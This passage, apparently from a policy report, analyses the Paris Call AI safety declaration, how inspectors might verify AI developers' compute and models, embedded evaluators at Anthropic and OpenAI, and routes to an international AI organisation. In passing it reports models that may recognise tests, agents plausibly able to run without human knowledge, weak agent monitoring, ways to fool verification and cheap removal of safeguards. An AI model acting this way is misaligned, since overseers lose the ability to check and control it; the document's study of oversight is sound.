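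The signatories come closest to creating an organisation in this commitment, where they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover. Such a mechanism could be anything from a mailing list to a permanent office. The whole declaration is voluntary, with no penalty, budget, secretariat or date for another meeting.

The table compares it with what the four speakers had asked of the Security Council, as Xinhua reported their requests.

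| Request to the Council | Who made it | What the signatories of the Paris Call agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards for testing models | Altman, Amodei | To establish a common framework supported by shared standards |
| A shared way to report or classify incidents | Bengio, Altman, Amodei | To share information, mostly through existing arrangements |
| Systems for verifying states' commitments | Amodei | No commitment |
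| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | To focus evaluation on this and other misuse, without a ban |
| Strong evidence of safety before building a system | Altman | To disclose known risks, with no condition on building |
| Mandatory sharing of agents' full records | Delangue | No commitment |

### A missing word

The Élysée and Dutch texts list four areas that urgently need "tangible and immediate results": transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves verification off the list.

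The simplest explanation is that Canada posted an earlier draft. Its page seems to have gone up about an hour before the French one, if both show local times. Canada might instead have objected to the word, but that would be surprising because it had signed the Call for Control, which also mentions verification.

The difference has little practical effect, because the sentence describes what participants agreed on in discussion, and the three commitments in the full Dutch text do not contain the word "verification". Still, two of the governments involved published different accounts of what they had found urgent, and the difference concerns verification, the job that would most need an international organisation.

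### Who signed

The Canadian page gives the first signatories:

- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain;
- four research and civil-society groups: Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri).

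The text remained open to others, and by the next day the Dutch government's list also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The list omits Sakana AI without explanation and has no section for research groups.

Britain is the most valuable addition because it has one of the strongest testing institutes and had refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit. Neither list includes the European Commission, or Germany and Spain, which both signed the Call for Control. France had gathered nine states, while the Nordic text had 26 after four days. However, France had also brought in companies, which the Nordic text addresses but does not include.

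*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had both sent senior people to the lunch at Evian, where Newsday named ten companies as represented. The other eight all signed in November. France therefore kept eight of the ten companies, but it lost Google, one of the three companies with the strongest models, and Meta, one of the world's largest technology firms.

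The number of companies also makes the declaration look broader than it is. Its most concrete promises come from "developers of frontier models". Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia for videos with artificial presenters, so those promises may hardly affect them. The promises apply mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, which shows that the US government was willing to listen. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all" on independent evaluation, alerts about serious incidents and the responsibility of developers. He overstated the result, since the US government, at least, had made no such commitments.

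### Should limits come first?

CeSIA, the Paris non-profit behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said the Paris Call was too weak, Stanciuc reports. The Paris Call sets no shared levels of risk at which every developer would have to stop or take the same precautions. Two companies could run the same test, find that their models give the same help to someone making a biological weapon, and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its promises.

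The Paris Call refers to the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, which went further than the Call in one respect. Each company promised to define the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company sets its own level, whereas CeSIA wants a common one.

In the declaration's defence, governments need a common way to evaluate models before they can set common limits. A rule about how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen means little if one laboratory tests the model with expert prompting and another asks it a few simple questions. The testing institutes have only begun to agree on shared methods, so if governments had agreed a precise limit in November, they might have had no reliable way to apply it.

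This is a good argument for starting with evaluation, but not for leaving out the next step, agreeing on limits. Governments had already recognised the need for both at Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. They hoped to discuss proposals at the next summit, in Paris, but it produced none. The signatories of the Paris Call could have set a date for turning their common tests into common limits. They did not, so CeSIA has reason to expect another delay.

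### The distance from Macron's organisation

Macron wanted an organisation that would keep people in control of AI and keep the best models from belonging to a few. The Paris Call makes some progress on control, through work on common tests and the promise of shutdown mechanisms. It does almost nothing about concentration. The signatories say they want AI to be "widely available to all", but no company promises to share a model, and no government promises to keep one available to its allies. Even if the United States had signed the declaration, repeating the order that angered Macron in June would not breach it.

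On the organisation itself, France lost ground between September and November. The first six states to sign the Paris Call had all already signed the Call for Control, in which leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution with a role in verification. In Paris the same six governments agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The weaker wording may have been needed to get the companies to sign, and it probably made it easier for Britain to join. The declaration uses the term "international organization" only once, where the signatories say that no state, company or international organization can manage all these risks alone.

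## Could inspectors verify what AI developers do?

Amodei asked the Security Council for systems to verify states' commitments, and the Paris Call promised none. Whether an agency could supply them depends on what it has to check. Inspectors might want to know who holds AI chips, how much computing went into a model, what the model can do, how well its developer guards it and how people use it. They could check some of this today at a company that cooperates, but much less in a country that wanted to cheat.

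Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give inspectors two tasks: confirming that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is, and confirming that the developer is not hiding other work. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months.

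### Who holds the chips

A chip registry would work much like a register of cars. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and buyer, owners would report every sale or move, and inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips with the records. This needs no new technology. But no international registry exists, and a new one would have to trace chips already sold.

Some AI chips will be hard to find. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which smugglers used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. With a registry, the official buyer would have had to produce the chips at the next inspection, so inspectors would have noticed the loss sooner. But the registry would not have shown where the chips went. Governments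 would need intelligence work to find them, supplemented by satellite images.

### A worked example

Developers train a language model on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the prediction. So training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens.

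Take a model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of training text:

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it does about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The developer therefore needs about 35,000 chips.

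Those chips would cost about $1 billion. With their cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 50 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes use. Chip suppliers, the electricity company, builders and many employees would know about the site, and a foreign government could probably find it.

Locating a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Some AI campuses now draw a gigawatt or more, so a run of this size could take up a twentieth of one while the other chips served customers. The estimate also depends heavily on efficiency. If each chip performed 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the run would total 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and at 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> it would total 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and days could not tell whether the developer had crossed California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

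### What the chips were doing

One remedy is for chips to keep signed records of their work. When the chip starts up, it checks that nobody has altered its software. It then logs what it runs and signs the log with a secret key, and inspectors compare the log with the developer's declaration. Many chips already have some of these features as protection against hackers. But a government that suspects the manufacturer of building in a back door has no reason to trust the signature. Owners might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

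Separate devices would avoid some of that distrust, because both sides could examine them before anyone installed them. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips and flag anything that did not fit the declared work. Inspectors could instead repeat a sample of the declared work on chips that both sides trusted, then use power meters to see whether the declaration accounted for all the computing at the site. Repeating the work is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different equipment, and a cheat might design code or data to fool the test.

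Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expected states to be able to get around the chip features and devices until researchers made much more progress. A year later, Gomes still listed older chips and the difficulty of checking so many records as obstacles.

Whistleblowing and staff interviews are closer to ready because neither needs new technology. A large project employs many people who could reveal a violation, and inspectors could compare their accounts. Nobody knows how well this would work against a state determined to hide a violation. Inspectors will learn less if the government shares the secret with only a few loyal people. A confidential phone line alone would also not be enough for engineers who fear prison.

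### Why training compute is a weakening measure

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. At that rate, developers could match the model in the example with about 12,000 chips after one year and 1,300 after three. The run with 1,300 chips would be at or below the lower end of the range that Baker and colleagues consider. Developers are also increasingly able to combine chips at several sites. For both reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspectors may have to check data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips, which would greatly increase their work.

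Inspectors should be able to detect the most advanced training runs for longer, because leading developers tend to put any savings into larger runs. A compute limit is therefore better at identifying the first company to reach a dangerous ability than at identifying later ones.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because much of the computing looks like ordinary use of a finished model. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The formula in the example leaves out the computing used to produce these attempts. Developers can also split that work between sites, because the chips do not need to exchange data as constantly as in ordinary training. "Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development" considers limiting the speed of connections between chips, so that a data centre could run models but not train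 large ones. Such a limit would probably still allow much of the work of producing attempts.

Developers also get better results by using more computing after training, for example by letting a model reason for longer or running many copies together. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so each chip in the example could produce about 200 tokens a second at the same efficiency. The 35,000 chips could then run 140,000 agents, each producing 50 tokens a second. Running models is often less efficient than training them, but even a quarter as many agents could do a great deal of work or damage, and their computing would not count towards the training total.

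Compute thresholds do not cover changes to open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and change them, and the most important changes are cheap. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The EU treats 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but no practical compute threshold would be low enough to cover such a small change.

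Gomes notes that the experiment also worked on a closed model whose owner let customers pay to train it further, and concludes that restricting open models does not address the real weakness. This is only partly right, because the owner of a closed model can watch for such changes and cut off the customer, while a developer that has published its weights can do neither. Gomes would rather build the controls into chips, so that they apply wherever a model runs. That might work for large models on future hardware, but people already run smaller ones on their own computers.

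### Testing what a model can do

Compute is only a proxy, so it makes sense to test the model itself. Outside testers already do this, and their methods are more developed than those for checking compute. No international body accredits these testers. The closest thing to a common standard for their working conditions is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. Testers can use it to document the access they had.

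Outside evaluators often get limited access. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it remotely. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and Anthropic could edit the summary. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured result depended heavily on how METR chose to analyse it, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

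Even with better access, inspectors might miss a dangerous ability. A test can prove that a model has one, but a test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers used the wrong method or that the model recognised the test.

Testing a finished model also comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose earlier in development. The danger may also lie in how a company monitors its agents, which testers cannot judge from the model alone. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge. METR published this in May, two months before the Hugging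 Face break-in, so inside access can produce useful warnings.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies pledged in an accord with the White House to use independent evaluators, and have since let outsiders work on their premises. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

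In its first large study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

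Access to Anthropic's private data let METR make a judgement that outsiders with only the public report could not have made. In the public report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using that version and other internal data, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

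Inspectors still cannot verify what AI developers do. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of progress in training methods and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

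These terms are still better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but it could have vetoed publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has given up that veto for the embedded team.

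OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, says Transluce's own access is not comparable to that. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

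Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

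An international inspector would need a legal right of entry that the company could not withdraw. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. The inspector would also need to choose what to examine, speak to staff in private and report in full to governments. Requiring approval of individual inspectors need not make inspections ineffective, since states can also reject particular IAEA inspectors. But China has little reason to trust a small Californian non-profit like METR to assess an American company when the main evidence is secret, and Washington would be equally reluctant to trust a Chinese evaluator.

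Even a full right of entry to these two companies would help inspectors verify only the work that the companies declared. METR's staff went where Anthropic invited them, and nobody asked them to check whether Anthropic had another data centre.

### Trade secrets and military use

Anthropic says it cannot publish some information, such as compute and training details, for commercial reasons. An inspector enforcing a compute limit would need that information but would not have to publish it. Inspectors could run agreed tests on the developer's premises and take away only the result, or use a small group of chips that both sides guard. The developer would still have to trust the inspectors' security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March 2026 that gave access to public AI models, and that others tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. An agency holding the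 secrets of every leading developer would attract far more capable attackers.

A similar difficulty affects inspections of how developers guard their model weights. Inspectors can review who has access and hire experts to try to break in. If the experts fail, the inspectors learn that one team could not break in within the time available, but not whether a foreign intelligence service already has.

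Inspectors can also check how a company uses a model internally. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

Military projects are the hardest to verify. The chips that train a chatbot can also train a system for planning attacks, and few governments would let a foreigner see such a system. An agreement could let inspectors count the chips at a military base without learning what they do, rather than exempt the base. A base with 5,000 of the chips in the example would need almost two years to complete the example run, so inspectors would at least have an upper limit on what it could have trained. But the count would also reveal to a rival how much computing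 power the base has and where to direct an attack.

### Which promises outsiders could check

In the table, "now" assumes that the developer and its government cooperate. "Within a few years" is a guess. Baker and colleagues set no date, and the timing depends on whether governments pay for the research, try the devices and let experts attack them.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? | Main difficulty |
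|---|---|---|
| Run agreed tests before releasing a model | Now | The model may behave differently in a test |
| Keep a working shutdown mechanism in the developer's own data centres | Now | Inspectors see only the systems they are shown |
| Wait a set time before using a new model for research | Now, with assessors on site | The company can end their access |
| Declare the chips in a known data centre | Now | The owner may have others elsewhere |
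| Stay below a compute limit in declared data centres | Perhaps within a few years | Chip records and sensors are not yet secure against cheating |
| Release only the version that inspectors tested | Perhaps within a few years | This needs trustworthy records of what the chips run |
| Operate no large secret data centre | Perhaps within a few years | Many chips are already in circulation |
| Train no dangerous model on a small number of chips | No | There are too many possible sites |
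| Let nobody copy the weights | No | A thief leaves the original in place |
| Prevent misuse of a model that people have downloaded | No | The developer no longer controls it |

Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to develop biological weapons may be the easiest promise to agree on, but it is also among the hardest to check, because it covers what people do with a model, perhaps on a single computer in a government laboratory. Inspectors would have to look for the weapons programme itself, and the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons does not provide for inspectors.

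## Could an organisation work without the United States or China, and be built in time?

The United States and China have the most AI to inspect, but neither has signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call. An organisation could still go ahead without them if its members had a large part of the AI industry, or could put pressure on the countries that do.

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compares countries by the performance of their AI chip clusters. Its estimate for May 2025 gives the same American and Chinese shares as the UN panel's report. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures electrical capacity instead. It counts 13.8 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. The total would reach 48.5 GW by 2030 if companies build everything they have announced.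 Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects far more construction, with 21 GW in Europe alone by 2031, but a similar American share.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of AI data centres in 2030, from announced plans | 73% | 5% | 22% | *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* |
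| Ownership of AI computing power in 2031, forecast | just under 70% | 15% | about 16% | Europe 2031 |

The 5% figure for China is probably too low, because it depends on what companies disclose. Training is even more concentrated than hardware. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

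The "everyone else" column includes the countries that signed the Call for Control and many that did not. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch's data, puts the whole European Union below 5%. Under the plans for 2030, the United States, China and Britain would have 81% of capacity. Britain had not joined the Call for Control by late September, so the text would cover less than a fifth of that capacity even if every country except these three signed. The Paris Call includes Britain but only eight other states, among them Bahrain and Sierra Leone.

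The Paris Call looks stronger when judged by the companies that signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three developers with the strongest models, are signatories. But of the five companies that owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), only Microsoft has signed. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, though their share may become much larger within a few years.

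American companies also run many of the data centres in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States. In 26 countries, all the investment that the review could link to an operator came from American operators, and in eight it all came from Chinese ones. Norway, which launched the Call for Control, had investment from both. A government can regulate any data centre on its soil, but the US government can also give orders to an American operator, and the two sets of orders may conflict.

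The signatories build and own little of what they want to control. But they have customers and a few irreplaceable suppliers, and some companies have signed.

### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Companies often apply European rules worldwide when that is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford has called the "Brussels effect". This should work well for testing and documentation, because a developer needs to test a model only once. It should work less well for rules that slow a developer down, because a company can respond by releasing its model in Europe later or not at all. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld from Europe a version of its Llama model that could process images.

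The United States has already retaliated against rules like these. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The EU resisted more than Canada did, and fined Google €2.95 billion in September. In December the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets.

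Europe's dependence on American models is the bigger weakness. The final penalty under a market-access rule is to ban the product, and a European ban would hurt the same users as the American order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline in June 2026. The threat of a ban becomes more believable as Europe gets models that could replace the American ones, which gives governments a safety reason to support Mistral as well as an industrial one.

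As a smaller measure, governments could buy AI only from developers that accept independent testing. The US government would find it hard to call this discrimination if European developers had to meet the same condition. A ministry can also change supplier more easily than a whole economy can.

### Why the ozone treaty's trade ban worked

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of a treaty that pushed outsiders to join. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. From 1990, members could not import the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Members later stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and banned imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. An outsider could avoid these measures by showing that it followed the treaty's rules. In 1990 the members also created a fund to pay the costs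 of poorer countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The founders made and used most of the chemicals, which gave them an advantage that the signatories of the two Calls lack. The treaty could take effect only once at least eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. On any of the three estimates above, an AI treaty with the same rule for computing power could not take effect without the United States, even if every other country ratified it.

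The United States was also one of the ozone treaty's strongest supporters, but in AI it would be the main outsider. Countries shut out of the ozone treaty's markets lost their supplier, whereas members of an AI organisation that shut out American AI would lose their own access to the best product.

Customs officers were also limited in what they could check. Members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They decided in 1993 that this was impractical. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would face the same problem.

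An AI organisation could copy the ozone treaty's fund more easily than its trade ban. The fund gave China and India a reason to join other than avoiding the ban, and most of the governments that want an AI organisation are already asking for the kind of help it provided.

### The machines that make the chips

TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest patterns of these chips on silicon. The machines' mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals the process needs. The Netherlands signed both Calls, Germany signed the Call for Control, and Japan signed the Paris Call. Together these three governments could stop the world from expanding production of advanced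 chips.

They would have great difficulty using that power against the United States. ASML makes the light source for these machines in San Diego, so Washington can restrict it. American pressure is a large part of why ASML has never shipped the machines to China. The Netherlands, Germany and Japan also rely on American troops for their defence. Using the power would first hurt chipmakers, mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, which have done nothing wrong. The effect would also be slow, because existing chips would keep working and TSMC could keep using its machines for as long as it could get parts and repairs.

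China can retaliate as well. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips costing a few cents each. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory within days, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

ASML's machines are the signatories' strongest form of pressure, but also the one they are least likely to use. The machines may be more valuable once the major powers have accepted an agreement, because inspectors could use ASML's records to help estimate how many advanced chips the world can make.

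### Promises made directly by companies

Belfield estimates that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. That is few enough for a group of governments to approach each one, as France did before the Paris Call. Washington would have less reason to retaliate, because American companies would be free to refuse.

But the US government can overrule the company. If Anthropic had invited a Norwegian or Japanese inspector to test its newest models, the June order would presumably have shut the inspector out with everyone else. Competition also limits these promises. A company loses little by sharing test results when its rivals do not, but a promise to delay a model is much harder to keep if Google, which did not sign, can release one in the meantime.

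### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have been talking to each other while other governments discuss how to manage without them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

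In September the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's announcement still called it artificial intelligence (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*). Berkowitz also reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other, which matters more than the difference in wording. The channel will be of little use if either government can decide after an incident that it was not serious enough to mention.

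Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States and China would also use the dialogue to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be the most useful part of the dialogue, because the two countries have no common testing network and cannot agree on what level of ability is dangerous until they measure ability in the same way.

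Afterwards Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement covers any "major military operation", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the word "major" could leave out a drone that picks its own target, and Bessent mentioned no way to check compliance.

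The United States and China remain rivals. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent described American technological leadership as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng notes that the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and a new dispute over tariffs could end the AI dialogue too.

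Still, these talks matter to anyone who wants an international organisation, because the United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in Epoch's estimate. A limit agreed between the two would cover nine times as much computing power as one agreed by all other countries. But those other countries would have no way of knowing whether either side was keeping to it.

### How long institutions take

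President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in December 1953. Governments adopted its statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. At that point the agency could not inspect all of a country's nuclear material. It gained that power only through agreements made under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first, with Finland, took effect in February 1972, more than eighteen years after Eisenhower's proposal.

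Other international efforts were faster. The IPCC held its first meeting in November 1988 and finished its first report in August 1990. Governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol thirty months later.

The table compares these periods with the speed of AI. It uses a doubling time of four to seven months for software tasks, a figure cited by the UN's scientific panel, to show how much growth would occur while governments repeated each effort.

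| Institution | Period | Months | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Resolution to first report, 2025–26 | 10 | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| IPCC | First meeting to first report, 1988–90 | 21 | 8-fold | 40-fold |
| Montreal Protocol | Vienna Convention to signature, 1985–87 | 30 | 20-fold | 180-fold |
| IAEA | Speech to statute in force, 1953–57 | 44 | 80-fold | 2,000-fold |

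The slower rate, a doubling every seven months, amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year, which is also how fast the world's AI computing capacity has grown since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. The faster rate may be more accurate now, since METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier rate. The 2,000 is not a reliable forecast, because trends like this can break. But even at the slower rate, governments that took as long to set up an organisation as the IAEA's founders did would start out regulating systems very different from those they had negotiated about. Amodei warned that agents could take over computers across the internet in six to twelve months, counting from September 2026.

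An AI treaty with a fixed compute threshold would be out of date before it took effect, but one that let members change the threshold later might keep up. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the limits on chemicals they already control by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. The new limits bind every member after about six months, including those that voted against, and no parliament has to ratify them. Under a similar AI treaty, governments would have to accept limits they had not yet seen, which the United States and China would be the least willing to do.

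### Four legal routes

Only a **new treaty** can give inspectors a lasting right to enter and oblige governments to act on what they find. It is also the slowest route, because national parliaments usually have to ratify it. Negotiators decide how many countries must ratify before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named countries, and it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its preparatory commission has still built a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests. The stations could detect the tests from other countries because the explosions shook the ground, which an AI training run would not do.

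A treaty can also take effect without the major powers. The International Criminal Court began work in 2002, four years after governments adopted its statute, and the United States, China and Russia are not members. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges. An AI agency that tried to investigate an American developer against Washington's wishes might face similar sanctions, and could lose access to the American software it would probably use.

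Governments that need to act quickly can apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. They applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a deal on tariff cuts, provisionally for 47 years.

A **General Assembly resolution** needs only a vote, so the UN's AI panel could report within ten months despite American objections. But the Assembly cannot order a state to admit inspectors or a company to hand over a model, so this route suits science, discussion and training.

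**Enlarging an existing body** can be quick when the new work fits its mandate. Members of the international testing network could agree among themselves to add countries and tasks. Changing a founding treaty can take decades. The IAEA's members approved a larger board in 1999, but by 2025 too few had ratified the change for it to take effect. An existing body also starts with its current members, and China belongs to neither the OECD nor the testing network.

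A **club charter** is a political agreement that others can join later. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began this way at the G7 summit in Paris in July 1989. It had sixteen members and no treaty, and published forty recommendations within nine months. More than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to them, many because banks are wary of dealing with countries on the task force's public lists. This is an encouraging precedent for France, but the founders included the United States and ran most of the world's main financial centres. Both Calls could grow in the same way, and the text published by the President of Finland invites other countries' leaders to endorse it.

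### Start with a club or wait?

Nuclear history offers evidence for both answers. When the Soviet Union was slow to respond to Eisenhower's proposal, the United States and seven friendly countries drafted the IAEA's statute without it. The Soviet Union joined the talks before the final conference, and both powers were founding members of the agency. With the Non-Proliferation Treaty, smaller countries had to wait years for the United States and the Soviet Union to present identical drafts, which they did in August 1967. The treaty opened for signature eleven months later. The United States, the leading nuclear power, took part in both negotiations, but it would be absent from a club of today's signatories.

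Several possible events in 2027 would help answer this question. If OpenAI and Anthropic publish their test results in the common format promised by the Paris Call, even though the US government never signed it, that would suggest a club can work for testing. It would be an even better sign if Google joined them. If Washington forbids the companies to share results with foreigners, the club will have little to do. A member's response to a first American threat would also be informative, since Canada gave way in two days over a tax while the EU has kept fining American companies.

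The case for waiting depends on the dialogue between the United States and China. It would become much stronger if the two governments published a definition of a serious incident, used their channel to deal with a real one, or agreed on a shared test for a dangerous ability. If a year of meetings produces no such result, other countries will have waited for nothing. They should also watch where companies build data centres, because the more computing power moves to the Gulf, Europe or South-East Asia, the more a club of those countries could control.

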